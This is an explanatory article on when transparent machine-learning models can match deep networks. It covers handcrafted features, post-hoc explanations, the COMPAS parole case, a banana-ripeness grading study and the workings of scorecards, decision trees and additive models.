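# When transparent models can replace deep networks: handcrafted features and why language resists them

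## Features, transparent models and deep networks

In machine learning, a predictive model uses a description of a case to predict something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether the writer of a product review was satisfied. A computer fits the model to labelled examples, which are past cases with recorded answers. Some models are short enough for a person to work through by hand. Others, especially deep neural networks, consist of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can follow their calculation from start to finish. People who need to check a model would prefer a readable one, but it may be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for many problems readable models sacrifice little or no accuracy, though much of the field has assumed otherwise.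 The difference in accuracy depends largely on what information the model is given and in what form.

### What goes into a model

Suppose a loan applicant is 41, earns 38,000 a year, owes 9,000 and has missed two payments in the past three years. Each of these facts is a feature, a measured or computed property of an example that a model takes as input. Thousands of such applications, with one row per application and a named column for each fact, make up tabular data. Somebody at the bank chose the columns, knowing from experience that missed payments often come before a default. A feature that a person defines in advance from knowledge of the task is a handcrafted feature, and feature engineering is the work of choosing, computing and refining such features. The most useful ones need not be on the form. Debt divided by income, here about 0.24, may well predict default better than either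 number alone.

A product review such as "The zip broke within a week and the shop refused a refund" has no columns. A person could add some, such as the number of words (12), whether "refund" occurs (yes), and how many words appear on a list of typical complaints (three, if the list has "broke", "refused" and "refund"). But somebody has to think of these features, and they don't capture everything in the sentence. The two examples fall at opposite ends of a range described in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021). The range runs from tabular data, where every feature means something by itself, to raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use alone.

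A deep network can start from the raw text of the review. Software splits the text into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last produces one number, the estimated probability that the review is negative. The weights start out random. During training, the computer compares the output with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over a great many examples. No one programs the network to look for complaints, but the numbers in its middle layers, called a learned representation, come to hold whatever helped the prediction. These numbers usually have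 no names. A network can also take the loan table as input, but the quantities in the table already mean something, so there is less for the layers to learn.

### Models that people can read, and explanations of those they cannot

A model is transparent when a person can read and follow its actual calculation, given its features. Rudin sketches a loan model that refuses applicants if they have a short credit history and at least one bad past account, or at least four bad accounts, or a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. Any one of these conditions is the whole reason for a refusal. The definition takes the features as given, so a model can be transparent even if its features need explaining. A rule that refuses everyone with a risk index above 7 is easy to follow, but an applicant learns little from it until somebody explains the index. A transparent model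 must also be short enough to read. A person can follow a weighted sum of three features, but not one with thousands of terms, even if anyone may inspect each weight.

A black-box model fails this test for either of two reasons that Rudin distinguishes. Its calculation may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as in a deep network, or its owner may keep it secret. Publishing every weight of a deep network lets outsiders run and probe it but does not make it transparent. A secret formula may be quite short, but outsiders may be unable even to query it.

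Researchers have developed post-hoc explanations for black boxes, in which a separate method explains a prediction after it has been made. Two such methods recur throughout this subject. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME. It makes thousands of altered copies of one case, for example the zip review with random words deleted, and records the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and lists the few words with the largest weights.

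*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. If the average predicted default risk is 10% and one applicant's is 30%, the inputs' shares add up to the extra 20 percentage points. Each share is a Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. It is the change in the expected prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

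Ribeiro and colleagues tested the accuracy of LIME's explanations on book and DVD reviews, using models restricted to at most ten words per review so that the words each model used were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. That is encouraging, but these models were simple enough to check, unlike a deep network. Rudin objects on principle that an explanation that always agreed with the black box would be an equivalent model, so the black box would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% is wrong. A substitute model can also reproduce the predictions nearly perfectly while relying on different features.

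### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right, usually on test examples that its developers kept out of training. It can make a model look better than it is. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 90% accurate but useless. Another model flags 80 borrowers, 40 of whom default. It raises 40 false alarms and misses 60 defaults, so it makes 100 mistakes and is also 90% accurate.

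F1 tells these models apart. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real (40 of 80, or 0.5), with recall, the share of real cases that the model flags (40 of 100, or 0.4):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that flags 80 borrowers scores about 0.44. The one that flags nobody scores 0.

Many models return a risk score and let the user choose the cut-off. For these, researchers often report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC depends on who is in the test set. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues describe a fertility medicine case where the reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases that any model would have ranked correctly.

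All of these measures can mislead when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on posts held back from training. When they tested it on 819 web pages about each topic, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much above chance. LIME's word lists showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

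A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing a model by the usual test would have led to the wrong one. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the right one once they saw the explanations. This is about the best evidence there is that post-hoc methods help catch faults. The classifier's features were plain words, so the example also shows that readable inputs do not make a model readable.

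### Why readability matters

The case Rudin cites most is that of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, gives the fullest account. At sixteen, Rodríguez took part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. He had served 26 years, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction, when the parole board denied him parole in July 2016. The board cited a high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a risk-assessment system that the company Northpointe sells to courts and prisons. Rodríguez found the cause on his own form. The evaluator had ticked "yes" for Question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

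Rodríguez could see the wrong answer but not the formula, so he had no direct way to show that the answer mattered. He compared forms with other inmates and found one man whose score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after a reassessment changed only that answer. A prison official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody issued a new score, and he went before the board again in January 2017 with the old one. This time he won parole, and he left prison in mid-May. Wexler argued in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to contest the system's logic.

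The Rodríguez case is a strong argument against secrecy but only an indirect one against complexity. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, let alone a deep network, and its documentation suggests a formula that people could read if Northpointe released it. Rudin describes the mistake as a typographical error, but on Wexler's account an evaluator made a judgement that contradicted the record. A transparent formula would not have stopped anyone from ticking the wrong box, but it would have let Rodríguez prove the mistake's effect in minutes.

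Complexity also creates more chances for data-entry errors, though. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that COMPAS uses 137 variables from a questionnaire. If clerks get each entry wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%.

The same study shows how an outside explanation can go wrong. The news organisation ProPublica had fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found a large weight on race, and concluded that the system was biased against Black defendants even after allowing for age and criminal history. That model assumed that the score changes linearly with age, but Rudin, Wang and Coker found that the relationship appears to be nonlinear. After they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, flexible models predicted the rest of the score almost as well without race as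 with it (boosted trees had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it). They infer that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, beyond age and criminal history, but they cannot confirm this because the formula is secret.

A more everyday reason to want a readable model is that people have information that the database lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. If they could see the formula, they would notice the omission and could adjust for it. These reasons do not apply to every decision, and the 2021 survey exempts low-stakes ones, such as which advertisement to show, and ones that a person can easily check afterwards.

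### The disputed trade-off

In the version of her article that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, Rudin's central claim is that for structured data with meaningful features, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers and much simpler ones after preprocessing. The complex classifiers are deep networks and large collections of decision trees, and the simpler ones are logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and short lists of if-then rules. Her main example is COMPAS. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as that commercial system.

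Much of the claim depends on the qualifier "after preprocessing". Rudin came to her view while helping to predict electrical failures in New York City from inspection reports, repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by 1% at most. The large gains came when the team could read a model, notice a problem in the data, fix it and try again. Rudin draws the bolder conclusion that readability often raises accuracy. One project described by a participant is weak evidence for that, and according to the 2021 survey, a team might manage the same repairs with a black box, though with more difficulty.

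The opposing belief, that accuracy and explainability trade off, is older and probably more common. The statistician Leo Breiman held a version of it in 2001. Gunning and Aha set it out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019, on behalf of a research programme at the US defence research agency. They wrote that there seems to be an "inherent tension" between predictive performance and explainability, since deep learning is often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees are the reverse. They illustrated this with a graph they labelled notional. Rudin had already criticised an earlier printing of that graph for having no data behind it and no units on its axes. Lundberg and Lee also started from a similar tension and offered SHAP as a way to cope with it. INFORMS, a professional society for analytics, reported that Rudin still told the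 audience at its 2026 conference that the trade-off is often simply wrong.

The two camps are partly talking about different kinds of data. DARPA's test problems were the analysis of multimedia and the control of autonomous machines, and Lundberg and Lee wrote of "large modern datasets". Rudin's claim covers tables of meaningful features, and the 2021 survey acknowledges that neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text. The camps do disagree about the loan application, and only measurement can settle that. For the review, the outcome depends on whether anybody can turn the sentence about the zip into features that let a transparent model perform as well as a deep network.

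## A test case: grading bananas by their average colour

A photograph is raw data, like the sentence about the zip, but sometimes a person who knows the task can reduce its pixels to a few meaningful quantities. Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023) did this for grading bananas in *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, and compared a decision tree with three deep networks. The study is small enough to follow from the photograph to the final grade.

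The authors withdrew the first version, a preprint, in September 2023, commenting that its "experimental methodology is lacking". A revised paper by Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues, *Stop Overkilling Simple Tasks with Black-Box Models, Use More Transparent Models Instead*, followed in 2024. Rizzo's doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Theory and Practice in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the revised study at greater length and reports the same accuracies.

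### From a photograph to three numbers

At the wholesale fruit market in Treviso, Italy, workers grade incoming crates of bananas by eye, from 1 (least ripe) to 4 (ripest). They treat all the bananas in a crate as equally ripe. The grade affects the price, so the market wanted software that could speed up the grading while still letting people check it. The dataset contains 927 photographs of crates, taken with one scanner under constant lighting and spread fairly evenly over the four grades. Market workers labelled the photographs.

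The team first shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. They then cut away the background, mainly the edges of the crate, with the help of SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches. This improved the results of every model, including the networks.

The team next corrected for differences in brightness. A computer normally stores a pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, and all three fall in dim light, so a ripe banana has quite different values in shadow and in full light. The team converted each pixel to a format that separates brightness from colour, normalised the brightness, and converted the pixel back. Finally, they averaged the red, green and blue values over the whole photograph, which reduced about 150,000 numbers to three.

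The decision tree receives only these three numbers and applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the average green is above a certain value. Each result leads to another test or to a grade. The three networks receive the photographs themselves. One is a small convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. MobileNetV2 is a larger convolutional network, designed for cheap devices and already trained on other images. The vision transformer, also pretrained, cuts a photograph into square patches and computes a representation of each patch in the context of the others.

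### Accuracy and mistakes

Rizzo and colleagues used 5-fold cross-validation. They divided the photographs into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They ran the whole procedure ten times with different random seeds, which makes 50 training runs per model.

| Grader | Accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Mistakes per 1,000 crates |
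|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on three colour averages | 97.2% | 1.0 | 28 |
| Small convolutional network | 93.5% | 1.2 | 65 |
| MobileNetV2 | 97.4% | 0.5 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 99.7% | 0.2 | 3 |
| Market workers | 75.0% | 5.9 | 250 |

The tree beat the small network and came within 0.3 points of MobileNetV2, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. The gap to the vision transformer is larger than that variation, so it is probably real.

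That gap is 2.5 percentage points, or the difference between 28 and 3 mistakes per thousand crates, so the tree makes more than eight times as many mistakes. The percentage points are the better guide when each mistake costs little and the total cost matters. All the models' mistakes were between neighbouring grades, so a wrong grade shifts a crate's price by one step, and a worker who notices can correct it. The market's staff can check the tree's grading rule, which may well be worth 25 extra mistakes per thousand crates.

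The number of mistakes matters more when each one is serious or someone has to deal with it. If these were the accuracies of a screening test for a disease, the tree would misclassify 25 more people in every thousand. Someone who handled complaints about wrong grades would have eight times as much work with the tree. Ratios can also exaggerate, since eight mistakes in a million against one is the same ratio but a negligible difference. A comparison of two accurate models should therefore include the difference in their error rates, the ratio between them, and the consequences of a mistake.

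All the models appear to grade better than people, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Three workers regraded 300 of the photographs and matched the original labels 75% of the time. If the labels were that inconsistent, no model could predict 99.7% of them, so something else must have lowered the workers' accuracy. A photograph on a screen may be harder to judge than fruit in a crate. Or perhaps the crates of one grade came from only a few deliveries and had nearly identical colours, which a model can detect more easily than a person. In that case the models would do worse on next season's bananas.

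The team enlarged the training set with rotated, cropped and blurred copies of about half the photographs. Cross-validation is fair only if each copy stays in the same part as its original, and the thesis leaves the details to a supplement. One of the small network's average scores must also be wrong. Its F1 (0.938) is higher than both its precision (0.930) and its recall (0.931), but F1 can never exceed the mean of the two. The error is probably a slip and does not affect the accuracies, but it is a reason not to rely on the third decimal place.

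### Why three numbers are nearly enough

The market workers told the team that colour was the most reliable sign of ripeness, and fruit research supports this. The systematic review *Non-Destructive Banana Ripeness Detection Using Shallow and Deep Learning* lists peel colour as the criterion consumers use most. Chlorophyll makes the peel green. As the fruit ripens, the chlorophyll breaks down and the peel forms more carotenoids, which are yellow and orange pigments.

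Colour also tracks properties that a camera can't record, such as firmness. *Integrated Transcriptomic, Proteomic, and Metabolomics Analysis Reveals Peel Ripening of Harvested Banana* divides the ripening of bananas stored at 25 °C for 21 days into four stages by peel colour, from mature green to fully yellow. Over the same period, the fruit's firmness fell from about 50 to 4 newtons per square centimetre. The peel changed only slightly during the first 15 days, so colour would be a poor way to tell a three-day-old banana from a ten-day-old one. Treviso's graders don't need that distinction. They assign the grade largely by colour, so the handcrafted features measure almost the same thing as the label, which is true of few prediction tasks.

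Averaging loses detail because it mixes brown patches with the yellow around them. In *Physicochemical and physiological changes during the ripening of Banana (Musaceae) fruit*, a study of three varieties grown in Colombia, the peel became yellower during storage and then less yellow as brown patches appeared. Some of the studies in the systematic review use seven grades, including "green tip" and yellow flecked with brown, which three averages would probably separate less well. The Colombian varieties also differed in brightness on the first day (49.5, 39.9 and 30.9), so thresholds learned on one variety may fail on another.

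The team also tried a support vector machine, which can separate the grades with curved boundaries instead of the tree's straight ones. It was less than half a percentage point more accurate than the tree, and Rizzo chose the tree because its boundaries are easier to explain. Because a more flexible model with the same kind of input gained so little, most of the 2.5-point gap to the vision transformer probably comes from what the averages leave out, such as spots and green tips, and not from the simplicity of the tree. Adding a fourth feature, such as the share of brown pixels, might therefore improve accuracy more than using a more complicated model would, though the team did not report testing such a feature.

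Even so, the features took work, because someone had to ask the graders what they look for, keep the lighting constant, remove the crate and correct the brightness. The team's code, published as *explainable banana ripeness classification*, has separate programs for standardising the brightness, computing the features and producing the explanations. The tree also needed an extensive search over its settings before it matched MobileNetV2. Rizzo acknowledges that the tree took more effort than the networks, which learned their own features from the pixels.

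### Colour regions and heat maps

Rizzo does not regard a decision tree as an explanation in itself. A list of thresholds on red, green and blue means little to a fruit trader, so the team turned it into a picture. If red, green and blue are the axes of a three-dimensional space, every colour is a point in it. Each threshold cuts the space in two, and the thresholds leading to a grade together mark out a region. The picture shows each grade's region in its actual colours, and a new crate's average colour falls in one of these regions. A worker can see that the software graded a crate 3 because its average colour is a yellow in the region for grade 3.

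The regions come from the tree's thresholds, so they describe its calculation exactly and cover every crate it could grade. They can also expose a fault before the tree misgrades any crates. For example, if the region for grade 1 contained a patch of brown, a worker would know that something was wrong.

The team used SHAP to explain the networks' predictions. For a given photograph, SHAP produces a heat map of the areas that counted most for or against a grade. Rizzo found that these areas looked random and did not correspond to any meaningful part of the image.

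This may reflect the choice of method as much as the networks. A mask can show which parts of a photograph influenced the grade, but ripeness is spread over the whole crate, so no location is more informative than another. A fairer post-hoc test would have shifted the colour of the entire photograph step by step and recorded where the network's grade changed. That would have given the networks an approximate colour map of their own.

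The team also ran a user study to find out which explanations people from the market preferred. Preferences may affect whether workers accept the software, but the market also wants workers to catch wrong grades, and a person can like an explanation without getting better at catching them. Other researchers have studied, with thousands of participants, whether a readable model helps people correct its mistakes.

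### Whether seeing the model helps people correct it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model, and the simpler of the two models was a formula that anyone could work through:

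price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, the team randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Two groups used this two-feature model and two used an eight-feature version that was about equally accurate. Within each pair, one group saw the coefficients and the other saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, chosen so that both models gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the team presented the model.

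After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate. Ten were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models overpriced them because they don't account for that ratio. One of these two was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives a price of $1,516,000.

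People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at predicting its output, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow it more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs (p = 0.5). Participants with a model did better than those without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying its prediction. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's inflated price less than the others did (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, showed the same pattern.

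These effects were real but small. According to the team's statistical tables, seeing the coefficients accounted for just under 1% of the variation in how far people moved from the model's price in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second. For the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, the size of the correction did not differ significantly between people who saw the coefficients and those who did not.

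The last two experiments looked at why transparency hurt. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own prices for all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again did worse without the message, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that a screen full of coefficients probably distracts people from the case in front of them. In the first two experiments, people who had just worked out the model's high price correctly may also have stayed close to it.

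Suppose a crate holds some green bananas and some brown ones. Their average colour could fall inside the region for a middle grade, and a worker who sees the point there on the colour chart may pay less attention to the fruit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest remedies including warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the model's details until they request them. For bananas, the warning could be a flag on any crate whose colours vary widely.

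Their results don't transfer directly, as they acknowledge. They tested one kind of model on one task, with members of the public who were not property experts. Market workers grade bananas for a living, and a coloured region is easier to take in than a column of coefficients. Transparency did help the researchers themselves. They invented their misleading apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price, and they write that this would have been much harder with a black box. A readable model seems to help someone looking for its faults more than it helps someone using it on case after case.

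More recent experiments give transparency more support, but they are weaker tests. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see plots of how a transparent model used each feature made smaller average errors in forecasting bicycle demand than people who could not, but the paper presents this as a descriptive trend. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) gave 42 people explanatory plots of a deliberately weakened model. Their average error was 99.31, against 120.56 for the model alone, so they corrected some of its mistakes. But there was no comparison group without plots, so we can't tell whether the plots or the participants' own common sense made the difference.

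### Harder tasks

Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on finding features that are intuitive to the model's users and sufficient for the task. When nobody knows enough about a problem to suggest such features, they recommend first trying strong black-box models to find out how hard the problem is. In Treviso even a small network reached 93.5%, which suggested that the task was easy and that a simpler model was worth the effort.

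Rizzo writes that simple or explainable solutions may not exist yet for some tasks, and gives language as the example. Features for language would have to be general, understandable to people and sensitive to context all at once, and handcrafting them is "often very difficult or impractical".

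## How transparent models turn features into predictions

The decision tree that graded the bananas is one of several kinds of transparent model. They differ in how freely their predictions can vary with the features, and the more flexible ones usually take longer to read. The loan models below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### Weighted sums and scorecards

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum, which includes a constant b, into a probability:

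s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The total s is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a loan model has a constant of −3, a weight of 2 on the ratio of debt to income, and a weight of 0.8 on the number of missed payments. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.24 and two missed payments gets s = −3 + 0.48 + 1.6 = −0.92, which corresponds to a 28% chance of default. A third missed payment would raise s to −0.12 and the chance to 47%.

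To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models this way and gives interpretability as a reason.

This simplicity makes the model rigid. Every missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.2, whether it is the first or the tenth and regardless of the applicant's income. The model can't represent a risk that falls with age and then rises again, or a feature whose effect depends on another feature.

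A scorecard, or risk score, is a weighted sum of a few features with small whole-number weights, so people can add it up without a calculator. Doctors use many scorecards. An example in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) includes one point each for high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older.

Finding good whole-number weights takes more than rounding, which can remove features from the model. Suppose logistic regression gives a constant of −2 and weights of 1.2 for any missed payment, 0.4 for debt above 20% of income, and 0.4 for less than two years in the current job. Rounding turns the weights into 1, 0 and 0, which removes the last two features. Multiplying by 2.5 first gives 3, 1 and 1, which keeps all three features in their original proportions. An applicant with missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.24 and a long-standing job then has 4 points. Dividing by 2.5 and adding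 the constant gives s = −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, a 40% chance of default. Rounding without scaling would have given 27%.

Real weights rarely share such a convenient multiplier. In *FasterRisk* (2022), Liu, Zhong, Rudin and colleagues first find many good models with few features and decimal weights. For each model, they try a range of multipliers and round the weights one after another, keeping the fit as close as they can. The user can then choose from the resulting scorecards. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) instead choose the points to maximise the value of the decisions that follow, counting correct alarms and subtracting false ones weighted by the harm they cause.

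Cut-offs also lose information. Debts of 21% and 90% of income earn the same point here, and *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) lists binning as one reason scorecards lose accuracy. Finer bands would recover some of the information, but *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a long table of unequal points is more work to use than a short checklist with one point per item.

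### Trees and rule lists

Every case in a decision tree ends up at one of the tree's end points, or leaves. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the values stored in the leaves, the prediction is

p = c₁ × [case is in leaf 1] + c₂ × [case is in leaf 2] + …

where one bracket equals 1 and all the others equal 0. Suppose the applicant's leaf holds 120 past borrowers who had missed payments and owed more than 20% of their income. If 42 of them defaulted, the prediction is 42/120, or 35%. A rule list is a tree with a single trunk: if the first rule applies, predict this; otherwise try the next rule.

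The standard method, CART (classification and regression trees), is greedy. It tries every threshold on every feature, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and repeats this within each resulting group without revising earlier choices. It can therefore miss features that are useful only in combination. Suppose a seed company sells one wheat variety for wet fields and another for dry ones, and has records of 400 fields, 100 for each combination of variety and soil. The crop failed in 10% of the fields where the variety suited the soil and in 70% of the others. Splitting the fields by variety leaves a 40% failure rate in both groups, and so does splitting them by soil. Since neither split improves the predictions, CART will stop or split on some other feature that looks slightly useful by chance. Yet a tree that uses both variety and soil makes 80 mistakes, compared with 160 for one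 that always predicts success.

Newer algorithms compare whole trees instead of single splits. They look for the tree with the lowest value of

share of mistakes + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must remove at least one mistake per hundred cases to pay for itself. The wheat tree with no splits costs 0.41, any tree with one split on variety or soil costs 0.42, and the four-leaf tree costs 0.24, so the search finds it even though its first split looks useless. There are far too many trees to try them all. The algorithms calculate the lowest cost that a whole family of trees could reach and discard the family if that is too high, which lets them prove that no better tree exists. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three rules that matched COMPAS in Broward County, does this for rule lists. The proof only covers the training data and the thresholds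 under consideration, and the search can become very slow when there are many features.

Trees handle combinations of features well but gradual change badly. If risk rises steadily with debt, a tree has to approximate the slope with a series of steps, one per leaf, and adding leaves means fewer past cases for estimating the value of each.

### Additive curves and the explainable boosting machine

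A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The link function g converts it to a scale on which the curves' values can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. With that link, the model is logistic regression if every curve is a straight line.

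In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The curve for age is −0.25 below 50 and reaches about 0.35 at 85. With everything else equal, a 90-year-old's predicted log-odds of death are therefore about 0.6 higher than a 45-year-old's, which would raise an 8% risk to about 14%.

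Another term in the model lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Researchers on a 1990s project had found the same pattern and rejected their most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. In an additive model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

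A GAM still can't represent the wheat fields. It would have to give low totals to both matching combinations of variety and soil, and high totals to both mismatched ones. But the two matching combinations together include each variety and each soil exactly once, and so do the two mismatched ones, so the matching totals always have the same sum as the mismatched totals.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) removes this limit by adding terms for selected pairs of features:

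g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a heat map with one feature along each side. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in *InterpretML*, a Microsoft software package. It fits the curves by boosting, in which each small tree corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. A toy example in InterpretML's *EBM Internals* has just three rows, each with a country and a number: Peru and 7 with an outcome of 450, Fiji and 8 with 550, and Peru and 9 with 350. With strict rotation between the features and a step size of 4%, training would begin like this:

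1. Start from the average outcome, 450. The errors are 0, +100 and −100.
2. Fit a tiny tree to the errors, using only the country. The average error is +100 for Fiji and −50 for Peru. Add 4% of each to the country's table, so Fiji gets +4 and Peru −2.
3. Recalculate the errors, which are now +2, +96 and −98. Fit a tiny tree using only the number. The best split separates 9 from the rest, so 7 and 8 get +1.96 and 9 gets −3.92.
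4. Go back to the country and repeat, normally until the error on held-out rows stops falling.

Each tree uses a single feature, so the trees for that feature add up to one stepped curve, which the computer can store as a table. In the finished toy model, Peru contributes −42.28 and the number 9 contributes −57.72, so the prediction for the third row is 450 − 42.28 − 57.72 = 350. Training in small steps prevents whichever feature comes first from being assigned all of the effect it shares with the others.

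By default, an EBM averages 16 models that the software trains on different samples of the rows, and the spread between them gives error bars for each curve. Since February 2024, the software has favoured greedy steps over strict rotation through the features. InterpretML warns on its *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page that this can change the curves, so the curves a user sees depend partly on the software version.

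The pair terms come last. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced a quick test called FAST to choose them. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature once to make four quadrants, then measures how much of the remaining error the quadrant averages would remove. It would find the wheat pattern at once. On an artificial problem with 11 true pairs, FAST ranked ten of them at the top in about ten seconds, while the most accurate competing method took almost a week. FAST is less reliable when there are many pairs. With 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, it needed at least a million examples to rank them reasonably well.

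An EBM doesn't normally include patterns that involve three features at once. The software allows them, but its overview of the model leaves them out, as Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) note in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. Size is probably the more common problem. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) explains that an EBM keeps at least one term for every feature, even an irrelevant one. With 500 features and the current default settings, a reader would face 500 curves and 450 heat maps. The curves describe the model exactly, but they may not make sense to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) repeats this caution, and the asthma term is an example.

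### What a good feature saves

Body-mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Suppose a decision tree has to pick out everyone with a BMI of 25 or more. If the table has a BMI column, the tree needs one split. If the table has only height and weight, the boundary is a curve, weight = 25 × height², which rises from 56 kg at 1.50 m to 100 kg at 2.00 m.

A tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate the curve with a staircase. Five height bands of 10 cm, each with its own weight threshold, take nine splits. For people between 1.70 and 1.80 m, the threshold would be about 77 kg. The tree then misses someone 1.71 m tall who weighs 75 kg (BMI 25.6) and wrongly flags someone 1.79 m tall who weighs 78 kg (BMI 24.3). Bands half as wide take 19 splits, and the boundary still has steps.

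A weighted sum of height and weight can only draw a straight line, so it can't reproduce the boundary either. In this case that matters less than one might expect. The curve bends so little over these heights that the best line stays within 0.8 kg of it, while the nine-split staircase is off by up to 5 kg. A GAM can draw the boundary exactly, because a logarithm turns division into subtraction:

log(BMI) = log(weight) − 2 × log(height)

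Each feature has its own curve here, and no pair term is needed. So the value of a handcrafted feature depends on the model that uses it.

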